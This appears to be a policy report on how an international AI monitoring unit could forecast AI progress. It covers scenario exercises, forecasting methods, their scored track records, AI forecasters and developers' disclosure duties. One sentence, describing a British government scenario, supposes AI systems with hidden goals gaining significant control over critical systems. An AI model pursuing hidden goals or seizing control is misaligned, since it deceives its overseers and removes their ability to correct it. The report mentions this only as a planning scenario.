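The OECD has come closest to producing official forecasts of AI. By June 2024 its Expert Group on AI Futures had identified 21 possible benefits of AI and 38 risks. According to the OECD's summary of that month's meeting, its foresight staff were preparing an exercise with Hypermind, a forecasting company, to estimate the probabilities of such developments. They planned to invite the experts to take part in July and to compare their answers with those of superforecasters. The method was new to the OECD, which described the exercise as an experiment.

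The OECD does not appear to have published the results as a separate set of forecasts. Some may have appeared in a 2024 OECD paper on the futures of AI governance, which Hypermind's *Learn more about the science of collective intelligence* lists among research with or about the company. In October 2024 the OECD organised a meeting of senior officials on the same theme around scenarios (OECD, 2024). In November the expert group agreed to concentrate on its comparative advantage, which it thought included scenario analysis. The OECD's summary of that discussion does not mention the forecasting exercise. No public source explains the change, and the change does not show that the experiment failed. Governments still have no public record of the probabilities the OECD asked experts to give about AI, so they cannot score them.

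*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper published in February 2026, sets out four scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves. It draws on a literature review, interviews with nine technical experts and trends extrapolated from data available up to October 2025. It also scores each scenario on the OECD's scales for nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. The paper does not represent the OECD's official views. The task lengths below are for tasks that AI systems would complete at least half the time in mid-2030.

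| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks | Using a computer for a specific goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once, then stops growing | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours |
| Progress Continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days | More than a month |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | More than a month |

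The paper gives a historical parallel for each scenario. For instance, airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, and researchers discovered new antibiotics more slowly once they had found the easy ones. The paper also describes eight variants in which some abilities are behind or ahead of the rest, such as one in which AI systems plan well but cannot learn from experience.

Hobbs and colleagues did not give the scenarios probabilities because they considered the evidence too uncertain. However, they reported that the performance the experts expected in 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although the experts considered a much wider range plausible. This amounts to a rough forecast without probabilities. A reader can't tell whether the experts gave the two middle scenarios a combined probability of 55% or 95%.

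The figure for Progress Stalls was out of date in the month the paper appeared. The scenario allowed for software tasks of 4 hours in 2030, but METR's estimate in February 2026 was already 12 hours. This would have counted as a miss if it had been a forecast, but the scenario still stands because progress could still stall at a higher level and no procedure required anyone to report the discrepancy.

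The OECD says that the paper setting out these scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report's chair, Bengio, was one of the nine experts interviewed for the paper, so the report and the paper are not independent.

### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published its second set of AI scenarios for 2030 in June 2026. The scenarios are built from "critical uncertainties", important factors that nobody can predict well. For the first set, begun in 2023, the office chose five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. For the new edition, the office updated the evidence, rewrote the stories and added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty alongside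 capability, access to models, security, adoption and global cooperation.

In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, progress slows after 2028 and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Slow Burn is fairly calm because organisations give AI little autonomy and defences mostly hold. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best commercial ones, and malicious use spreads.

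In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI keeps improving until it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, and allied countries agree on safety standards, but confirming that states comply remains hard. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces large numbers of office workers and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The United States and China race each other, and AI systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems.

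All five scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it would change. An international unit would likewise need to leave the monitoring body's own rules out of its scenarios. Augmented Growth would suit such a unit well, since a monitoring body exists to solve the compliance problem in that scenario.

The office excluded estimates of likelihood from the report's scope, but the report still contains some judgements about likelihood. One of its key findings is that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", and even the lowest score on its capability scale represents systems substantially better than those of 2026. Just four months earlier, the OECD paper had treated a plateau as plausible. A government that used only the British scenarios would never test a plan against a plateau, because the office had in effect judged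 a plateau too unlikely to include.

### Whether the unit should publish probabilities

Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. They compare advanced AI to a war over Taiwan, which American planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They add that a probability alone is of little use to someone choosing a policy. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening cannot tell whether a given action would lower that to 10% or leave it at 20%. Their report is a synthesis of published work, drafted largely by language models under human direction, and they did not test whether planners make better decisions with scenarios.

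Advocates of probabilities reply that nobody can score a scenario, so its writers never find out how wrong they were. A set of scenarios without probabilities also lets readers choose the comfortable one. A finance minister who does not want to pay for inspectors can plan for Slow Burn, and the office that wrote it has no probability to cite in objecting that it is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring on comfortable futures, but the warning relies on the minister's self-discipline. Probabilities can be comforting too, since the same minister might hear "10%" and stop listening, even if the event would be a catastrophe.

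The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The RAND report also calls for forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, and says the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether forecasters are well calibrated. It advises officials on how to use forecasts, while the advocates mostly argue about what forecasters should publish. A unit could follow both by publishing probabilities alongside scenarios and asking governments to test their plans against every scenario, including the unlikely ones.

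The unit could not simply attach a percentage to each existing scenario, though. A set of scenarios must cover every possibility without overlap for its probabilities to add up to 100%. The OECD's scenarios leave some possibilities out, and the British ones overlap, since the real future may contain elements of all five. A vivid, detailed scenario also tends to be less likely than it feels. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each produce 64 combinations, which have an average probability of about 1.6%.

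A workable method is to forecast the measurable things on which the scenarios differ. The unit could ask what METR's time horizon for the best available model will be on 30 June 2030, and divide the answers into under 2 days, 2 to 24 days, and more than 24 days. Those ranges roughly separate the OECD's scenarios, and anyone could check the result in 2030, provided METR could still measure tasks that long. J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock made the general case for combining scenarios with forecasts in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. The same year, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, wrote three scenarios about the AI industry and tensions between the United States and China, and used them in a pilot project that asked a crowd for forecasts, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020).

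Conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated action or event occurs first, would address RAND's complaint about bare probabilities. The unit might put the chance that AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2028 at 30% if states take no action, and at 20% if they agree on a cap on training compute by the end of 2027. The ten-point difference would give the minister an estimate of the cap's effect. But only one of the two conditions can come true, so the unit could never score the other forecast or test that difference.

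How much precision a government needs depends on the decision. If it would prepare for an event at a probability of 5%, it need not wait for the unit to choose between 10% and 30%, and it can use a good scenario to find gaps in its plan. But if it can pay for inspectors either this year or in three years' time, it has to know which is likely to be more useful, and it can't learn that from a scenario.

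## How accurately AI progress can be forecast

A forecasting unit needs a method, and a rough idea of how wrong that method usually is, to tell a government whether inspectors will be more useful this year or in three years. It could extend past trends, model how much compute future systems will need, survey experts, run tournaments or markets, or ask AI systems for forecasts. Researchers have used all of these methods to forecast AI progress, and enough of their forecasts have reached their target dates to be compared with what happened.

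### Extending a trend

The simplest method needs only dated measurements, such as the training compute of each year's largest model. An analyst plots them on a scale where each step multiplies the quantity by ten, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The analyst then extends the line to estimate the quantity on a future date, or when it will reach a given level. The scatter of past points around the line gives a rough range for the estimate.

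Training compute for leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to a RAND review of the main forecasting methods by Sarma and colleagues. If a treaty capped training runs at a thousand times the size of today's largest, developers would reach the cap in 3.9 years at sixfold growth or 5 years at fourfold. The treaty's drafters would therefore know roughly when to schedule a review.

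The main weakness of extrapolating a trend is that it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, because it relies on whatever drove past growth continuing. It also needs a measure that can keep rising. Leading models' scores on MMLU, a test with exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. Many models then scored in the high 80s, so the test no longer showed much about how fast they were improving.

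### Modelling the compute that AI will need

Forecasters have no trend to extend for an ability that no system has yet. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead used estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to work out how much compute it might take to train a comparable AI system. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford in each future year. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount passes the required amount. Because every input is uncertain, the output is a probability for each year.

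Cotra's median was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that later analyses, which put newer data into models of this kind, give central estimates around 2030. The method is very sensitive to its inputs, and estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. A thousandfold error in the compute requirement would move the date by four or five years if affordable compute keeps growing fourfold to sixfold a year, but by 25 years if it doubled only every two and a half years.

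In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to this approach, in which AI systems take over some AI research and speed up further progress. His model suggests that AI could go from slightly accelerating research to replacing researchers within a few years. The result depends mostly on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, which is also unknown. Nobody has systematically replicated either model. Both are more useful for identifying which assumption a date depends on than for predicting the date, so a unit should probably publish their results as projections.

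### Asking experts

In a survey, people who work on AI estimate how likely an event is by certain dates, or the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened. The organisers report the median answer and the spread. Surveys can cover questions for which there is no data, and repeating a question shows whether opinion has changed.

Forecasts of when AI will reach human-level abilities have changed a great deal in a few years. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. On Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

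Forecasters who use evidence well should revise their dates in both directions about equally often, because if they expect to bring a date forward next year, they should do it now. The long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that both experts and crowds reacted too slowly to new evidence, even though some recent revisions have gone the other way. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

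Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 older predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. They found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction, although the dataset was small. Experts know the technology but have no track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it has not arrived.

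A newer type of survey partly solves this problem by including questions whose answers will be known sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design of the panel, known as LEAP.

### Tournaments and markets

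The organiser of a forecasting tournament writes questions with resolution criteria, collects probabilities from many people, and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Participants can often read each other's reasons and revise their forecasts. The organiser usually publishes the median, because individual errors partly cancel out. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Forecasts from both methods can be updated after news much faster than those from an annual survey.

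These crowds tend to be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, which found that stated probabilities generally matched how often events happened. But it also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A monitoring body would mostly ask about consequential matters, so it could not rely on the general result.

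Crowd forecasts are least reliable for distant events. Few traders will tie up money until 2040, and when there are few traders, a wealthy one can move the price. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies may want to do this. Organisers also need criteria they can check, so they often define AGI more narrowly than researchers do, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

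Company spending is a cruder market signal. Large technology companies planned to invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, which suggests they expected rapid progress. But they may also have been motivated by fear of falling behind competitors.

### Scoring the results

Governments can compare these methods only if the unit scores them all the same way. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04 if it happens, since (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it doesn't. If she is well calibrated, her 80% forecasts come true four times in five, and her average score on them is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she said 95% each time instead, her average would worsen to about 0.18. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

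Besides being well calibrated, a useful forecaster must give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If half of all questions resolve "yes", someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25, but their forecasts are useless because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones.

Measuring calibration takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 20 forecasts at 80% could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 right. With 200 such forecasts, the usual range is about 149 to 171, or 75% to 86%. A unit that asked ten large questions a year would take decades to establish whether it was well calibrated.

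Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 1%, and another puts it at 5%. If no catastrophe happens, the first scores 0.0001 and the second 0.0025. The gap is tiny, and both expected a quiet year. If they made the same forecasts every year, it would take about 73 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Their disagreement matters in the meantime, because a government might accept a risk of 1% but not one of 5%.

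Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes testing forecasters of catastrophe on related outcomes that occur more often, such as security incidents short of disaster and the test scores of unreleased models. This would at least expose careless or badly calibrated forecasters, but it might not show whose estimate of the disaster itself was better. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

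### The record on AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-documented test so far of how accurately AI progress can be forecast. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four of those concerned AI benchmarks and competitions, and both the experts and the superforecasters had given low probabilities to what happened.

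| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each result is counted as an event that happened, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than 0.25. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But they were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four scores at once. The results are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Similarly,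 a unit with fifty questions about benchmarks might have far fewer than fifty independent tests of its judgement.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A unit should publish the trend forecast next to its own, so that governments can see whether the staff's judgement improves on it.

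The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. A unit therefore could not correct its forecasts by assuming that all technology arrives earlier than forecast.

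In a more recent LEAP survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The longest horizon measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Most of the increase expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

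Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. With the 4.6-month doubling time that the UN Panel gave for 50% horizons, the forecast would have been 5.3 hours. The panellists may have had good reasons to doubt that the faster rate would last, but forecasters who extend a trend still have to judge which part of the past to extend.

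In another LEAP survey, participants forecast AI scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecasts for 2030 were low, and the institute reminded readers of the earlier underestimates in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60%. If they are right, the unit would want to know their other forecasts.

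Famous public predictions have often overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are a very small sample, and the site selects the most prominent ones. Still, those two failures concerned AI's effect on workplaces, while the worst underestimates concerned tests.

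### The surprises of 2026

Benchmark results in 2026 show how quickly a reasonable forecast can go out of date. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

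The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 a major update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and every correction turned a failure into a success, the update would explain 42 points of the rise, and systems would still have gained about 50 points in fourteen months.

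The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21% in the same results. A forecast of the best score could therefore be wrong by a factor of two just because one model was released shortly before or after the deadline.

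AI progress is hard to forecast partly because test scores don't rise steadily. On a new and very hard test, they stay near zero while systems improve, then rise steeply, and then level off near 100%. Suppose a system solves 5% of the problems, so its odds of solving one are 1 to 19. If those odds double every six months, the score after a year is 17%. If they double every three months, it is 46%, and if they double every two months, it is 77%. An analyst with only one or two low early scores can't tell which of these rates applies. A measure such as the time horizon is easier to extrapolate because it has no upper limit, although METR needs ever longer tasks to measure it.

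Forecasters also expected mathematical discoveries to take longer. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. The median for 2030 was 20%, according to Bazir in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). The 20% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.64.

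Metaculus collected forecasts from 293 people on the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, and the answer was no. Nine months after the deadline, GPT-6 Astra had passed 85% on the benchmark's hardest tier. A forecaster who had confidently answered "yes" would have scored badly despite understanding fairly well where AI was heading. For a body planning inspections, a forecast range of dates for reaching 85% would have been more useful than a yes-or-no answer about one deadline.

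### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters. They take a written question and produce a probability, usually with reasons. A system built by the company Cassi AI, for example, breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and removes irrelevant or old material. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring superforecasters for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system could update thousands of forecasts every day.

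Testing such systems on past events can be unreliable, because a system may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them in a search. *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts several claims of superhuman accuracy for this reason. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using only questions about events that have not yet happened. Every two weeks it draws 1,000 questions from prediction platforms and from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of protests. Forecasts on the data-based questions range from seven days to ten years ahead.

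In 2024 the researchers recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to answer 200 of the questions, chosen at random. Over periods of up to 180 days, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's and 0.122 for the best AI model. That model had help from crowd forecasts on prediction platforms, and the best model without them scored 0.136. AI models did worst on questions about combinations of two events, where they had to judge whether one made the other more likely.

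By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before.

The institute had twice predicted the date of parity by extending the trend in AI scores. *How well can large language models predict the future?* put it in late 2026, and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put it in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. AI reached parity about four months before the central estimate, well within the range. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel had expected AI to beat their benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's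 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. That forecast could still prove right, because AI systems have matched the human score but not clearly beaten it.

An attempt to extrapolate from training compute had been less informative. In 2024 Karger and colleagues estimated that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the 95% range ran from about 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹. At recent rates, training compute would take four or five years to grow from the low end of that range to the high end. Abaluck found that compute estimates were unavailable for most recent closed models, so nobody can say with confidence whether the 2024 estimate was right.

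Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to the claim of parity in *Not So Fast* on the grounds that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The top system on a leaderboard with hundreds of entries may also owe its position partly to luck. Abaluck corrected for this in June by choosing the best model using only earlier results, and found it about as good as the public's median forecast but worse than superforecasters. His figures cover 2025 and early 2026, though, so they may miss the latest gains.

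*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more important problem for a forecasting unit. AI systems are given the crowd's current forecast on questions from prediction platforms, so they could do well by copying it. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the crowd's forecast, and none beat it by a statistically reliable margin. AI systems must have some skill of their own, because they also do well on questions based on data, which have no crowd forecast to copy. But many of a monitoring body's questions would have neither an active market nor a long series of data.

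Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the old human baseline. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, its spring 2026 contest had 173 AI forecasters and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions. The professionals have usually won, but by a smaller margin each time in 2026. A team of the ten best AI systems trailed them by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the last gap was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

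A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a unit would have to choose systems by their past scores and keep checking them, rather than average every system available. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus contest with human entrants. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

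For most short-term questions, then, a unit could use AI systems as routine forecasters and save its human experts for difficult cases. It is less clear how well the systems would do on AI policy, because some of the questions used to test them are about unrelated subjects. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings and that Metaculus has used questions about podcast rankings. New systems appear on the main ForecastBench leaderboard 50 days after submission, so their first rankings don't measure the accuracy of their forecasts for 2029. Alexander also considers it an open question whether AI forecasters will do as well on conditional questions, which governments would need in order to compare policies.

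### Which questions a unit could usefully answer

The record of past forecasts supports some confidence about measured quantities and short periods, and much less about social effects or distant dates. The horizons below are judgements based on that record, and a unit would need to adjust them as it scored its own forecasts.

| Question | Reasonable horizon | What the unit could publish |
|---|---|---|
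| Training compute | About three years | A range based on the trend |
| Time horizons | About one year | A wide range, with the growth rates behind it |
| Score on a particular test | A few months | A range that allows for a sudden jump |
| A dated event with clear criteria, such as a model's release | About six months | A probability from people and AI systems |
| Effects on jobs and growth | A year or less | A range, with the experts' disagreements |
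| Arrival of AGI | None with a proven record | A spread of dates under a stated definition |
| A rare catastrophe | None with a proven record | A rough size of risk, with forecasts of related smaller events |

Three years is a reasonable horizon for forecasting training compute because the growth rate has stayed within a fairly narrow range. Growth of four to six times a year compounds to 64 to 216 times over three years, so the high estimate is 3.4 times the low one. That is precise enough to tell whether a threshold will soon cover two companies or twenty, provided the unit also forecasts how many companies can afford training runs above the threshold. Compute forecasts are less useful for predicting what those companies' models will be able to do.

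AI's effects on society depend on how fast organisations change as well as on what AI can do. US factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into large productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Both precedents are relevant, but they lead to very different forecasts. AI's current effects are also hard to measure, and a unit that relied on users' own estimates could start its forecast from the wrong figure. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

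A date for AGI would deserve the least weight of any forecast, although it would attract the most attention. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That 26-year range is too wide for officials to use in scheduling inspections. The panel's narrower question about when AI systems would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is more useful. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Officials will be able to use METR's measurements to check which group was closer.

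## What forecasters and inspectors would give each other

METR can measure only the models that developers let it test, so officials who use its figures to score forecasts may not learn what the best systems can do. Inspectors with a right of access could test those systems. No monitoring body will have enough inspectors to watch every data centre, so forecasters could in turn help them choose where to go first.

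### What outsiders can and cannot see

Much information about the physical side of AI is public. Chip makers report their sales to investors, data-centre builders apply for permits and grid connections, and satellites photograph the sites. Anyone can test a released model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outside researchers could use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power.

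Public sources reveal much less about unreleased models, planned training runs, and how far AI systems already automate research inside companies. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that states cannot act together on a capability threshold if they don't know that a system has crossed it. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish-Norwegian call for an institution that could convene states when this happens. But companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they learned little from them about what else the model could do.

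A forecast that leaves out unreleased models starts from the wrong point. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best released one, and time horizons double every 4.6 months, the internal model's horizon is about 2.5 times as long. A forecaster who saw only released models could get the growth rate right and still underestimate the best internal model's horizon by that factor at every date.

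Companies publish some figures on automation, but they measure different things. Google reported that AI generates half of its new code, according to Chan and colleagues. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the share of AI-generated code inside his company at about 90%. Anthropic also reported that its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average. None of these figures measures the share of research that AI systems do. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower.

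### What developers must disclose

The European Union has some of the strongest powers to examine AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order developers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). These powers do not include a right to enter data centres. The office can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

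The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The office also needs to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of July's break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

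Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers models that a company uses only internally, unless it builds and uses them solely for scientific research. But the company has to submit a detailed report only when it puts a model on the market. Until then, regulators mainly have the company's general safety framework, which contains little about any particular model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with internal use more directly, by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. Developers must send a summary to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators amended the bill to remove these assessments from the public disclosure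 rules, make the summaries confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The law's supporters see it as a way to produce evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes this case. It also says California still has to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Kwon and Casper identify a more basic problem for forecasters, which is that the state receives summaries rather than the underlying test results and has no independent way to verify them.

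New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in January 2028, a year after the first disclosure duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of September 2026, and the three states will accept equivalent federal standards if Congress passes such a law, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

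Other governments ask for less. Bello writes that in 2025 the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained above a set amount of compute, and that China exempted unreleased systems from its final 2023 rules on generative AI. Canada was still consulting on transparency in September, when Geist (2026) urged it in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* to make companies publish their safety policies.

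All of this information goes either to the public or to individual governments' regulators. An international unit would get the confidential part only if those regulators agreed to share it, and their confidentiality rules may forbid it.

### What each level of access adds to a forecast

Forecasters could work from public information, reports that developers must file, or what inspectors find on site. Suppose member states ask whether a developer will complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of next year.

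Public data are best for setting an upper limit on how much training a site can do. If satellite images and chip sales suggest that a data centre holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity, the site needs about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A site that opens in June therefore can't finish such a run alone by December. One that opens in January could, but outsiders would not know whether the chips were training one large model, running fifty small experiments or answering customers' questions.

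One draft treaty, published by If Anyone Builds It, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts. Each report would include the training code and an estimate of total compute. Forecasters could use these reports to see which runs of that size were planned, and would only have to estimate whether each would finish on time.

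Regular reports could also cover models already in use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Developers would report, among other things, how internal models differ from public ones, how long the internal models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A unit that received the same figures every quarter could start to extrapolate trends from them.

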